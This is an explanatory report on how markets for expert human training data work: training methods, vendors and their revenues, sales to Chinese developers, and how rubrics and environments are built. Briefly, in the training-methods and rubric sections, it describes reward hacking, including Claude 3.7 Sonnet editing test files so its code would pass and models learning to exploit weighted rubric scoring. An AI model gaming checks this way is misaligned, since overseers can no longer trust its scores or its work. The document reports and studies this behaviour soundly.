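# How markets for expert human training data shape which AI capabilities appear

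## What is expert training data, and how does a model learn from it?

Expert training data is material that specialists such as doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists write or judge to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. AI companies that develop leading general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, buy this data from vendors, firms that recruit the experts. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a CNN report by Gold, profiles Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford University's medical school and now teaches chatbots to diagnose and prescribe. Experts like her grade a model's responses, and the model improves by trial and error.

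### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at guessing the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of writing. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but is hard to use. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on training models, gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of France. The model may respond by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because in its training text one quiz question usually follows another.

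Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it turns a model that predicts text into one that answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

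### One contract, three methods

Suppose an AI company wants its model to summarise a forty-page supply contract for a finance director. A commercial lawyer can help in three ways, and each teaches the model something different.

The lawyer can write the answer herself. Training then goes through her summary token by token, raising the probability that the model gives to each token she wrote. After a few thousand such pairs, the model's summaries resemble hers, with the cap on liability near the top and the boilerplate gone. This method, called supervised fine-tuning, teaches form well, but Verma points out that a model trained to imitate can at best match the person it imitates, and that nobody can demonstrate every situation that requires judgement. He learned this from a model he had trained on records of people using a search engine. Although the people searched again when their first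 results were thin, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Similarly, the lawyer's examples would flag an odd termination clause without teaching the model what makes a clause odd enough to flag.

The lawyer can also compare summaries instead of writing one. The model produces two, and she records which is better, creating preference data. AI companies have usually used this data to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any summary a score. If it scores one summary *a* and another *b*, the standard formula puts the chance that a person prefers the first at e^a / (e^a + e^b), so scores of 2 and 1 correspond to a 73 per cent chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the recorded choices, and then adjusts the main model towards summaries that score highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, captures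 qualities that the lawyer recognises but would struggle to put into words, such as tone or clarity. It is a weaker source of facts because, as Lambert notes, the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may misstate the liability cap. People also tend to favour long and flattering answers, and training can reinforce those preferences along with the useful ones.

Her remaining option is to write a task, which is an instruction together with a way to score the attempt. She might score summaries of this contract with a rubric, a weighted list of what a good one has to contain: the $2 million cap, the 90-day notice period and the exception for fraud. A summary earns points for each item it includes and loses points for any clause it invents. The model writes a batch of summaries, a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores each one, and training makes the behaviour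 that earned high scores more likely. This loop is the basic form of reinforcement learning (RL).

The way models are trained helps explain why buyers want tasks on which a model's attempts vary in quality. A common family of methods compares each attempt with the average of its group. Suppose four summaries score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, for an average of 0.5. In the simplest version, the best summary gets a weight of +0.4, which makes the model more likely to write similar ones, and the worst gets −0.4, which makes similar ones less likely. The middle two get zero and have no effect. If all four had scored 0.5, the model would have learned nothing from them. For an article published by the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at AI companies and at firms that build training tasks. They likewise report that a model learns nothing from tasks it always passes or always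 fails. A contract that is trivial to summarise is therefore worth little to a buyer, even if the lawyer working on it is very good. According to Lambert, many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves in 20 to 80 per cent of its attempts.

In this method, the model never sees a summary written by the lawyer. It may learn to write a better one than she would have, as long as her list covers what makes it better. But if she forgets to list the tax indemnity, a summary that mentions it scores no higher, so training doesn't push the model to include it.

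AI companies combine these methods, usually in the order given here. RL can only reinforce good attempts if the model produces some, so a model that cannot yet write a recognisable summary will score zero every time and will not improve.

### Why code and mathematics came first

A model trained on example answers learns to reproduce the expert's text. When the model's own attempts are scored instead, there is no text to reproduce, and the grader's score is the only guide to how the model should change. A training run may return to the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, with several attempts each time, so a person can't grade every attempt.

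This was easy to arrange for mathematics and code. Lambert gives the example of adding up the prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final figure from the model's answer, compares it with 77 and awards one point or none. If the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the model's code on a few inputs and checks the outputs. Once someone has written a problem, a program can grade the answers without a person reading them.

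OpenAI's o1, in late 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, soon after, were the first models to use this kind of training successfully. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and AJ (2025) observed that o1 improved most on its predecessor in fields where there was a clear way to check the work. Current models are far ahead of o1, but those early results set the order in which fields improved, which depended on how easily the work could be checked and not on how useful it was.

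Even an automatic check can reward the wrong behavior. Patel and AJ describe how heavy use of software tests trains models to pass tests, which is different from writing good code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, sometimes edited the test files so that its code would pass. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require, and it is one reason writing a check takes skill.

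No short program can check whether a contract summary is good. Instead, an expert can write her standards down once, as a rubric, and another model can apply them to every attempt. OpenAI did this for medical answers with the help of more than 260 physicians, whose rubrics became a public test, HealthBench. Patel and AJ concluded more generally that whatever can be measured can be improved through RL. If they are right, training a model in a field depends on people who can write good measures for it.

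Brendan Foody, chief executive of the vendor Mercor, says that in most fields the measure has to come from a person. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a recorded talk, he compared a model that judges its own slide deck to a student who marks his own homework. He said a leading model asked to write criteria for its own mistakes might get half of them wrong, and that training cannot work with that much noise. Foody sells expert labour, so he has an interest in this view. He conceded exceptions, including mathematics, some code, and computer security, where one AI agent can attack while another defends. A weaker model can also learn from tasks that a stronger one has written.

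Lambert, who builds models, holds a narrower version of the same view. Synthetic data, which is made by models instead of people, has largely replaced human example answers, because models now write better ones than most people can produce in quantity. People are still needed for work at the limit of what models can do and for establishing which answers are right. Some evidence suggests that even this overstates the need for experts. OpenAI trained its models to handle unsafe requests better using a rubric, a model as judge and only synthetic data. But the people at OpenAI knew what they wanted a refusal to look like. The case for experts is strongest when the buyer could not recognise a good answer without help, as may be true of a company that wants sound advice on maritime liability.

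### From crowd workers to specialists

Most of the people who did this work in the early years were not specialists, since a task like choosing the better of two friendly answers about sleep does not require a medical degree. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became standard, on roughly 10,000 example answers, mainly written by people, and on preference comparisons for some 33,000 prompts. For ChatGPT, which followed at the end of that year, vendors hired thousands of people to write answers as a helpful assistant would and to grade the model's responses.

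beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, a long excerpt from a 2026 investigation in The Verge and New York Magazine, describes what went wrong. Training on ratings had produced chatbots that were very good at sounding clever and still unreliable, and around the start of 2025 people in the industry began to worry that progress was levelling off. Programming was the exception, because there a model could try things and find out whether they worked. AI companies set out to build comparable tests for other kinds of work, and between them paid professionals billions of dollars to write the criteria.

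Foody dates the shift to specialists about a year earlier, as 2024 approached. Both accounts can be right if the change came in stages, with demand for hard questions from qualified people coming first and large-scale demand for scoring criteria coming only after o1 had shown what scored tasks could do. By June 2025, according to Patel and AJ, AI companies were recruiting people with science doctorates to write both the questions and the scoring criteria.

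The range of work has since widened a great deal. Companies have advertised for chefs, police sergeants, wildlife scientists and, in one case, experts in the humour of North American teenagers. Barber and Denain found that demand was growing fastest for office work, such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records. This work is often set inside an environment, meaning the files, software or simulated website in which the model attempts its tasks. Developers also still collect preference data. In the document that accompanies its 2026 model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The short passage on these workers doesn't include their professions or any sums of money.

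Training has become more divided by field. In a recipe that several developers adopted in 2026, a company must first decide which specialist models to build. It trains each one separately on its own examples and RL tasks, then trains a single final model to learn from all of them. Lambert counts nine specialists behind the Chinese model Kimi K3 and more than ten each behind DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

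### What a benchmark shows

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that people use to compare models. Anthropic reports Claude Opus 5's results on benchmarks for legal work, health care and office tasks, as well as on the longer-established ones for code and mathematics. Scores like these are the basis for most public claims about which fields AI has become good at.

A score is evidence of ability, but it can be misleading. When a grader approves a model's work on a hundred test contracts, we can only infer how the model will handle the contract on the finance director's desk, and that inference gets weaker the harder someone has trained the model for the score. Verma saw an extreme case in one of his runs, where the score used in training held steady at 0.50 while the share of questions the model answered exactly right fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

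In a talk for Sequoia Capital, Foody gave an example closer to the market. Mercor trained an open Chinese model, GLM 4.7, on 1,800 professional tasks, using about $500,000 worth of computing, and its score in corporate law rose from 4.7 to 26.6 per cent. Mercor was reporting results for a product it sells, on a benchmark it made. The results are good evidence that training on one kind of task can raise a model's score on that kind of task, but weaker evidence that a law firm would notice the improvement. Foody said the model also improved on tests built differently, including GDPval, which covers work from many occupations. That is better evidence that the model had improved more generally.

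Researchers also haven't settled whether post-training creates abilities or brings out those the model already gained in pretraining. In Verma's experiments, on one or a few processors, RL raised accuracy on the first attempt by about two points, while the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The model became more reliable at what it could already do but did not become able to solve a wider range of problems. Lambert thinks this describes light post-training, but expects it not to hold for the leading models as AI companies put more computing into the later stages. The distinction may not matter much to the finance director, since she can't use an ability that appears once in 64 attempts. It matters to an AI company buying legal data because the company could be getting a new skill or more reliable use of an existing one.

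Either way, the prompts that a company buys determine which topics its model practises. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and Foody's customers often start from a leaderboard they want to top. Even if models are good at the things companies have bought data for, the purchases may not be the cause. A model might be good at contracts because its pretraining text contained many of them, because practice in programming also improved its close reading, or because it is larger than the last model. A sensible buyer would also spend money where models were already close to succeeding, in which case the purchases would match the abilities without having caused them. The question is whether buyers' choices determine where AI ability appears or mostly follow it.

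## Who buys and sells it, and how big is the market?

A handful of AI companies pay for most expert training data, so a change of plan at one of them can determine whether a vendor spends the next quarter recruiting chemists or tax accountants. These companies' spending is hard to establish because the vendors are private, and most figures come from leaked documents, unnamed insiders or the vendors' own announcements.

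### The sellers

Scale AI and Surge AI are managed annotation firms, which take orders from AI companies, find workers, check their work and deliver the finished data. According to *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 article on the industry, Scale drew its workers from a platform called Remotasks. Surge's platform, Data Annotation Tech, was smaller, recruited more selectively and had tighter quality controls. Edwin Chen founded Surge in 2020 after a decade at Twitter, Google and Facebook. He had repeatedly struggled there to get good human-labelled data in large amounts, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*. Moreau (2026) writes in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* that Chen built the firm without outside investors and still owns 75 per cent of it.

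An expert marketplace starts with a large list of people and matches them to projects. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting tool. Handshake ran a job site for college graduates for over a decade before it began selling AI training work in 2025. They compete with micro1 and Turing, which started out supplying programmers. A marketplace's list can be much larger than its active workforce. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor's funding announcement, describes more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". By an earlier Mercor count, around 30,000 people work on its platform in a given week, less than one per cent of that number. Handshake has moved away from the pure marketplace model. It now employs about 800 experts full time, according to *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

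Specialist firms such as Mechanize, Deeptune and Bespoke Labs build environments, which takes software engineers as well as subject experts. Barber and Denain found that Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing now sell environments too. One founder said these larger firms have an advantage because "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a big project faster than an AI company could hire. Mercor bought Deeptune in July 2026, after Deeptune had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that Mercor's chief executive had backed Deeptune.

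Companies that make software have an advantage in building imitations of it, since they know where users get stuck. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, which makes laboratory software for biologists, and OpenAI has shopping partnerships with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think these partners probably help to make environments or tasks, but they do not know the terms. Other software owners refuse to cooperate. Amazon has sued Perplexity over its AI shopping tool and blocks most AI agents from its site, so anyone who wants a model to practise shopping there probably has to build an imitation of the site.

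AI companies also make data themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing", and Anthropic and xAI have advertised jobs building environments. Interviewees said that a company that does the work itself avoids the vendor's margin and keeps its training priorities secret, and that in some fields, AI research above all, its own staff are the experts. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can also build tasks from what its users do. In China, dissatisfaction with vendors appears to be another reason. bayesiansapien (2026), a blog that summarises Lambert's account of Chinese developers, reports that the developers found bought data relatively poor and that their researchers spend a lot of time building environments.

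### What vendors earn

The most detailed figures available are for Mercor, and come from financial documents reported in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (July 2026). *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026) describes that article at length in Chinese. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Its annual rate had reached $2 billion by June, and it told investors to expect $2.8 billion by the end of the year.

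Gross revenue is everything a vendor bills its customers, before it pays its contractors. If an AI company pays $150 for an hour of a lawyer's time and the lawyer receives $100, the vendor records $150. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, so it kept roughly $205 million of the $614 million. That has to cover its other costs, including salaries and running AI models. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running the models as on its employees' salaries.

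An annual rate also needs care, because it is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A rate of $2 billion means that Mercor billed about $167 million in June, compared with an average of $102 million a month over the half-year. The June figure is plausible. Mercor reportedly pays some 30,000 contractors about $4 million a day, or $1.46 billion a year. If that is two thirds of what customers pay, then customers pay about $2.2 billion. The two figures are consistent, but they are not independent, since both probably come from Mercor. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* gives an older figure of $1.5 million a day, which by the same arithmetic implies that customers paid about $820 million a year. Combining the older payroll with the newer revenue would wrongly suggest that Mercor keeps nearly three quarters of what it bills.

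| Vendor | Revenue | Valuation | Origin of the revenue figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026; annual rate of $2 billion in June | $20 billion, November 2026 | Company documents, through 茄子 |
| Handshake | Annual rate of nearly $1 billion in 2026, up from $550 million in January | Not known | Two people familiar with its finances, through The Information |
| Surge AI | About $1.2 billion in 2024; $1.4 billion in 2025 | $15 billion to $30 billion, discussed in 2025 | Forbes for 2024, through 虎嗅网; Moreau for 2025 |
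| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024 | Over $29 billion, 2025 | Press reports, through *Feeding the machine* |

These figures cannot be used to rank the vendors, because they cover different periods and only Mercor's and Handshake's are clearly gross. Surge's 2025 figure is the least reliable. But the growth is hard to dispute. Handshake's rate rose from between $5 million and $10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year.

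Newer firms' revenue claims deserve more suspicion. 虎嗅网 describes orders in China that pass through several layers of subcontractors, each of which could count the same money as revenue. It also describes Chinese vendors that have included gambling turnover in their sales.

Investors have nevertheless paid high prices. Mercor announced on 10 November 2026 that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. The round included a tender, in which employees sell some of their shares, so some of the money may not have gone to the company. The valuation is ten times Mercor's annual gross revenue at the June rate, but about thirty times what it keeps after paying contractors. AfterQuery, a younger seller of training data, was worth $300 million in April 2026 and a reported $3.2 billion by September, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷*, another Chinese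 article. Investors paying these prices are assuming that demand will keep growing quickly and that vendors will keep a larger share of what customers spend.

### A few buyers

About 91 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that develop general-purpose models, according to *揭秘Mercor* (茄子 and 周, 2026). This group includes Google DeepMind and younger companies such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, few organisations can place very large orders, so if two or three of them lost interest in chemistry, few other customers could keep the chemists busy.

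Buyers want different kinds of data. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies trailing the leaders tend to prefer example answers for supervised fine-tuning, because large-scale RL is hard to set up and examples are easy to add to an existing mix. But a vendor can sell the same tasks to several AI companies, and exclusive access costs four to five times as much. When buyers choose the cheaper, non-exclusive terms, competing models train on the same tasks and may well improve at the same things.

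Depending on so few customers is dangerous for a vendor, particularly when those customers can do the work themselves. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work, rose from about 27 per cent in 2025 to 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor forecasts 46 per cent in 2027 and 56 per cent by 2030. At 56 per cent, Mercor would keep more of what an AI company pays than the experts receive, so the AI company would have a strong reason to hire the experts directly.

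Mercor plans to find more customers besides the model developers. In its documents, it lists the financial companies Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi, and forecasts that start-ups and large corporations will together bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028. It expects model developers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Foody describes the plan as helping a business to take an open model, which anybody can download, and train it further on the business's own work. If this happened, a bank or a hospital group could order data that no AI company had thought worth buying, and many more people would help choose which fields the data covers. But these are forecasts for investors, and in mid-2026 the other customers accounted for about nine per cent of revenue.

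### Meta, Scale and the secrecy of orders

A vendor that serves several competing AI companies learns what each is trying to teach its models. In June 2025 Meta bought a large stake in Scale, and Scale's other big customers had to consider whether a competitor might now see their plans. In *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, Buteau cites that month's Reuters report that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. He concludes that neutrality had become part of what a vendor sells.

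Scale's rivals benefited from its deal with Meta. Handshake had only just entered the business at the time, and Mercor was much smaller than it is now. But the deal does not explain all of their growth, because AI companies were buying more expert work from everyone. Scale had also been losing ground before the deal. In 2024, Surge took in more than $1 billion to Scale's $870 million. The deal probably sped up a shift that better recruitment and tighter quality control had begun.

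A breach at Mercor later caused similar alarm. On 30 March 2026 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and video interviews with experts, and allegedly offered copies for $1 million each. Kannegieter reports that Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because the theft might have revealed how AI companies develop their models. Meta had not resumed them by late July, according to 茄子. No outsider has established how much training data the hackers took. Meta's decision to pause work over a possible leak suggests that AI companies think their data orders could reveal their plans and want to keep those orders secret.

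### Sales to Chinese developers

American vendors also sell to Chinese AI companies. The usual estimate, which Forbes published, is that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* says two entrepreneurs told Forbes they had heard the figure from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, so it is third-hand. It also covers data labelling broadly, with no separate amount for environments.

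Two other figures cast doubt on the Forbes estimate. 虎嗅网 puts the entire Chinese budget for advanced data at one to two billion yuan, at most about $300 million. The two estimates may define the data differently, but it would be odd for Chinese companies to spend more with American vendors than they spend in total. Mercor's own sales to China are also small. 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Post story that relied on Forbes, gives China's share of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 as about two per cent. By December, Mercor's chief executive was saying that the share was below one per cent, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Two per cent of Mercor's June revenue rate is $40 million a year, so other vendors would have to sell about $460 million for the Forbes estimate to hold.

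There is better evidence that sales happen than of how large they are. In an investigation of 11 November 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk named nine vendors, including Mercor, Surge, Turing and AfterQuery, but warned that the type of work and the strength of the evidence varied. It said it had reviewed data indicating that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. SemiAnalysis said it believed that Surge had sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments played a major role in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. If that is right, buying data helped two Chinese companies improve their models quickly, but this is an informed belief, and EconoTimes mentions no measurement behind it.

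Sales to Chinese companies have become a political problem for the vendors. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, argues that a firm should not hold American government contracts while helping Chinese companies that the Pentagon has blacklisted. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that the government could stop the sales under existing law. In December the founders of Mercor's competitors micro1 and Scale publicly criticised its Chinese business. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it has Chinese customers but denied helping them to copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Information reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, citing two people who know of the plan, that Mercor intends to open an Asian office in 2027 and to seek customers that include Chinese developers.

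It will face local competition there. UniPat, a Chinese vendor less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating in September 2026 to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba leading the round and Tencent taking part. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models, so UniPat could face the same questions about neutrality as Scale did. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), which describes the talks, also reports that Chinese buyers now train models with and without a vendor's data to see whether it helps, and blacklist vendors whose data is messy. An American ban on sales would therefore hurt Chinese developers less than it would have a year or two earlier, though how much less depends on whether the local data is as good.

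### How much do AI companies spend in total?

The Verge estimates the market at over $10 billion for 2025, but the largest vendors' combined revenue was at most about $3.4 billion. That total includes Surge's $1.4 billion, Scale's 2024 revenue (assuming it held steady), less than $614 million for Mercor, and at most $550 million for Handshake, which reached that annual rate only in January 2026. The rest would have to come from smaller vendors and in-house teams, or from a broader definition that includes more than expert work. Adding up vendors' revenue can also count the same dollar twice when one vendor hires another.

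Buyers' spending offers another way to estimate the market's size. *本周AI项目推荐* (黄, 2026) reports Handshake's estimate that several leading AI companies each spend close to $1 billion a year on human data. Handshake benefits if the market looks large, but it also sees many orders. Five such companies would spend about $5 billion in total, before counting smaller developers and Chinese ones. Vendor revenue for 2026 suggests a market of similar size. If Mercor's annual revenue rate rises steadily from $2 billion in June to the $2.8 billion it forecasts, it will bill about $1.8 billion over the year, and Surge and Handshake could bring the three vendors' total to around $4 billion. This evidence is consistent with a total market of $5 billion to $10 billion in 2026, though that range would be too low if The Verge is right about 2025.

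In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. The figure is often repeated, but Anthropic may not have spent that much, and RL environments are only part of what it buys. The amount is still large compared with the contracts that Barber and Denain heard about, which were often worth between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million per quarter. At $1 million a quarter, $1 billion would pay for 250 contracts running all year, and people at Anthropic would have to specify and check all of that work.

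AI companies spend far more on computing than on human data. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. If OpenAI is among the companies that Handshake had in mind, its human data costs about a twentieth as much. The difference is much smaller for a single task. Mechanize estimates that an AI company uses around $2,400 of computing on each task during RL, and most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to buy. Mechanize sells tasks, and its estimate makes expensive ones seem like good value. But the reasoning is sound, because a buyer who saves $500 on a badly made task may waste several times that in computing.

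Data costs little compared with computing, so a leading AI company could afford to buy it in many more fields than it does. The company is probably limited less by money than by a shortage of researchers who can specify a project in a field such as veterinary medicine and judge the results. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy but managing them and controlling quality are hard. One founder said that the firm's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of making enough good tasks.

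## What do the experts make, and how is it checked?

An AI company may tell a vendor only that its model gives poor answers about chemistry or commercial leases and that it wants better ones. The vendor has to turn this request into tasks that a grader can score repeatedly without an expert present. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for his March 2026 report in The Verge and New York Magazine, which is the fullest account of how vendors organise this work. Confidentiality agreements stop those workers from describing their tasks in detail, so most of what outsiders know about the products comes from datasets that vendors and researchers have chosen to publish.

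### Recruiting and instructing the experts

One of Dzieza's interviewees, a former journalist he calls Katya, answered a LinkedIn advertisement from the company Crossing Hurdles. It led her to Mercor, where an AI called Melvin interviewed her on camera and asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job if she would sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Because software conducts the interviews, a vendor has little reason to limit their number. Katya has applied for dozens of projects and got three.

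Some projects have formal entry requirements. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), Scale AI recruited 182 professionals to write legal and financial tasks. The lawyers needed a law degree, and the finance specialists needed a master's degree, a chartered analyst's qualification or at least six years' experience. Everyone also had to pass an internal assessment. Writing a good task takes more than the field knowledge these credentials show. The insiders whom Barber and Denain interviewed also wanted skill at prompting and a sense of how people use AI products. One thought a heavy user of Anthropic's programming tool might be better than an AI researcher at finding the limits of what models can do.

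The new recruits then get their instructions, often in a Slack channel for a project already under way. Managers refer to the buyer only as "the client", and Katya never learned whose model she was training or why. A lawyer in that position has to guess whether the model will advise other lawyers or members of the public, which affects how much a good answer should explain. Asking for guidance may not help. A television producer told Dzieza that such requests got a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with the caption "Use your judgment".

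Better managers would only partly solve this, because experts find it hard to state their own standards as rules. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, studied two experts who spent six months refining written rules for labelling what tutors say to pupils. Models that followed the finished rules matched the experts' labels 57.8 per cent of the time. The researchers then had six models apply the earliest draft of the rules to new transcripts, and asked experts to label the cases on which the models disagreed most and give reasons. A model rewrote the rules from these answers, and accuracy rose to 64.9 per cent after only a few more hours of expert time. This was one project, and labelling is simpler than writing legal advice, but the result suggests that a vendor may learn more from experts' reasons for their decisions on hard cases than from longer guidelines.

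### How a rubric works

On Katya's first project, hundreds of people wrote prompts, an ideal answer to each and a rubric, which is a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours. Some buyers want rubrics only for prompts that their model cannot yet handle, so vendors ask for "stumpers", requests that make the model fail. These are hard to write because models fail in unexpected places. A model may solve advanced physics problems but recommend a change between train lines that don't connect. The demand for stumpers also gives writers a reason to submit vague or unfair prompts, which make models fail too.

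Suppose a lawyer writes a task in which a tenant wants to leave an office lease early, and the model has to read the lease and advise. The lawyer lists five criteria worth 40 points, and the model produces two answers.

| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the tenant can leave on 30 September | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gives 31 March as the last day for notice | 10 | 10 | 10 |
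| Warns that the tenant cannot leave if it owes rent on 30 September | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Gives the landlord's address for notices | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Advises the tenant to keep proof of delivery | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The score is the points met divided by the points available, so both answers get 30/40, or 0.75. But a lawyer would prefer answer B, because a tenant who follows it has to look up an address, whereas one who follows answer A may be stuck with years of rent. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how weighted sums let an answer make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones, and how a model can learn to do this. One remedy is to award points for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them.

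Suppose two more answers meet all five criteria, and one also warns that the tenant must remove its partitions before leaving, at a cost of $200,000. The lawyer forgot to list this warning as a criterion, so both answers score 40/40 and training does not favour the one that includes it. An answer that meets all five criteria but invents a right to a refund also scores 40/40. The lawyer can add an 8-point penalty for inventing rights, which would lower that score to 32/40, or 0.80, but only if she thinks of it beforehand.

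PRBench aimed to make such omissions less likely. Its experts wrote between 10 and 30 criteria for each of 1,100 tasks. They rated each criterion on a six-level scale from critically important to critically detrimental, then gave it a weight between −10 and 10. Each criterion had to test one thing and contain all the information needed to check it, and together the criteria were meant to cover every aspect of a perfect answer. One criterion penalized answers that discussed an irrelevant section of the American tax code.

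Complete coverage is very hard to achieve. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI measured what can happen without it. They trained a small open model on medical questions, using rubrics and a fairly accurate grader. Three leading models then compared its answers with the original model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they judged overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

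About 90 per cent of the weight in those rubrics rewarded answers for including certain content, and under 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted material. Software generated the rubrics, so these figures may overstate the problem in rubrics written by experts. But physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, the public medical test, and about 76 per cent of their weight also rewarded including content. An expert can list the facts an answer needs far more easily than all the ways it could mislead. The researchers did not test whether adding more penalties would fix the problem.

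Rubrics that people write still seem much better than those that models write. In *RubricBench* (2026), people chose the better of two answers correctly 92 per cent of the time with human-written rubrics and 61 per cent with rubrics written by Google's Gemini. The same switch cut Gemini's own accuracy from 83 to 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that when a model wrote three rubrics for the same coding task, scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as they did when a grader reused one rubric. Averaged over many tasks, though, the three sets were about equally good at separating working code from broken code.

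The grader can often be a fairly basic model. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that cheap models could grade well with a rubric. Without one, they gave nearly every answer much the same mark, except on questions they could answer themselves. This supports the vendors' argument that buyers are paying mainly for the expert's rubric.

### Model answers and reasoning traces

The expert often also writes a "golden output", an ideal answer to the prompt. It can serve as an example for supervised fine-tuning and as a check on the rubric. If the lawyer's golden output earns only 34 out of 40 points, either the answer or the rubric needs work.

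Some buyers also want a reasoning trace, a record of the steps that lead to the answer. In a worked solution, the expert writes these steps afterwards. Dzieza found workers writing in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, explaining every step they had taken. For the lease, the trace might cover the clause on early departure, then the tenant's rent account, then the deadline for notice. The trace may be tidier than the expert's actual thinking. An experienced lawyer who goes straight to the right clause may not know how she found it, so she has to make up a reason that a model can follow.

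In step-by-step marking, a person marks each step of a model's written solution as good, bad or neutral. The best-known example is PRM800K, a dataset OpenAI released in 2023 with about 800,000 such marks on solutions to mathematics problems. OpenAI used them to train a reward model that could spot a faulty step even when the final answer was right. The method needs a lot of human labour. Later reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, learned mathematics mainly from scores on their final answers.

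A recorded work session captures what an expert does, including the files she opens, the searches she makes and the figures she changes and then changes back. It can preserve habits she would never think to write down. A model may still fail to learn them, as Verma's model did when it imitated people using a search engine.

Current models write their own reasoning during RL, so people have less need to supply the steps for problems a model already solves occasionally. AI companies can also save a model's successful attempts as examples for later training. Human traces remain useful where the model has no successes to build on, or where a good example is easier to produce than a reliable grader. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that supervised fine-tuning was growing particularly for work in which a model alternates between thinking and using software.

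### Environments

Barber and Denain describe an environment made from a code repository, the folder that holds a program's files and the history of changes to them. The vendor restores the repository to a point when the program had a known bug and failed some of its tests. The model gets an operating system and the usual programming tools to fix the bug, and the grader runs the tests. Repositories are fairly cheap to set up, so each one often contains a single task.

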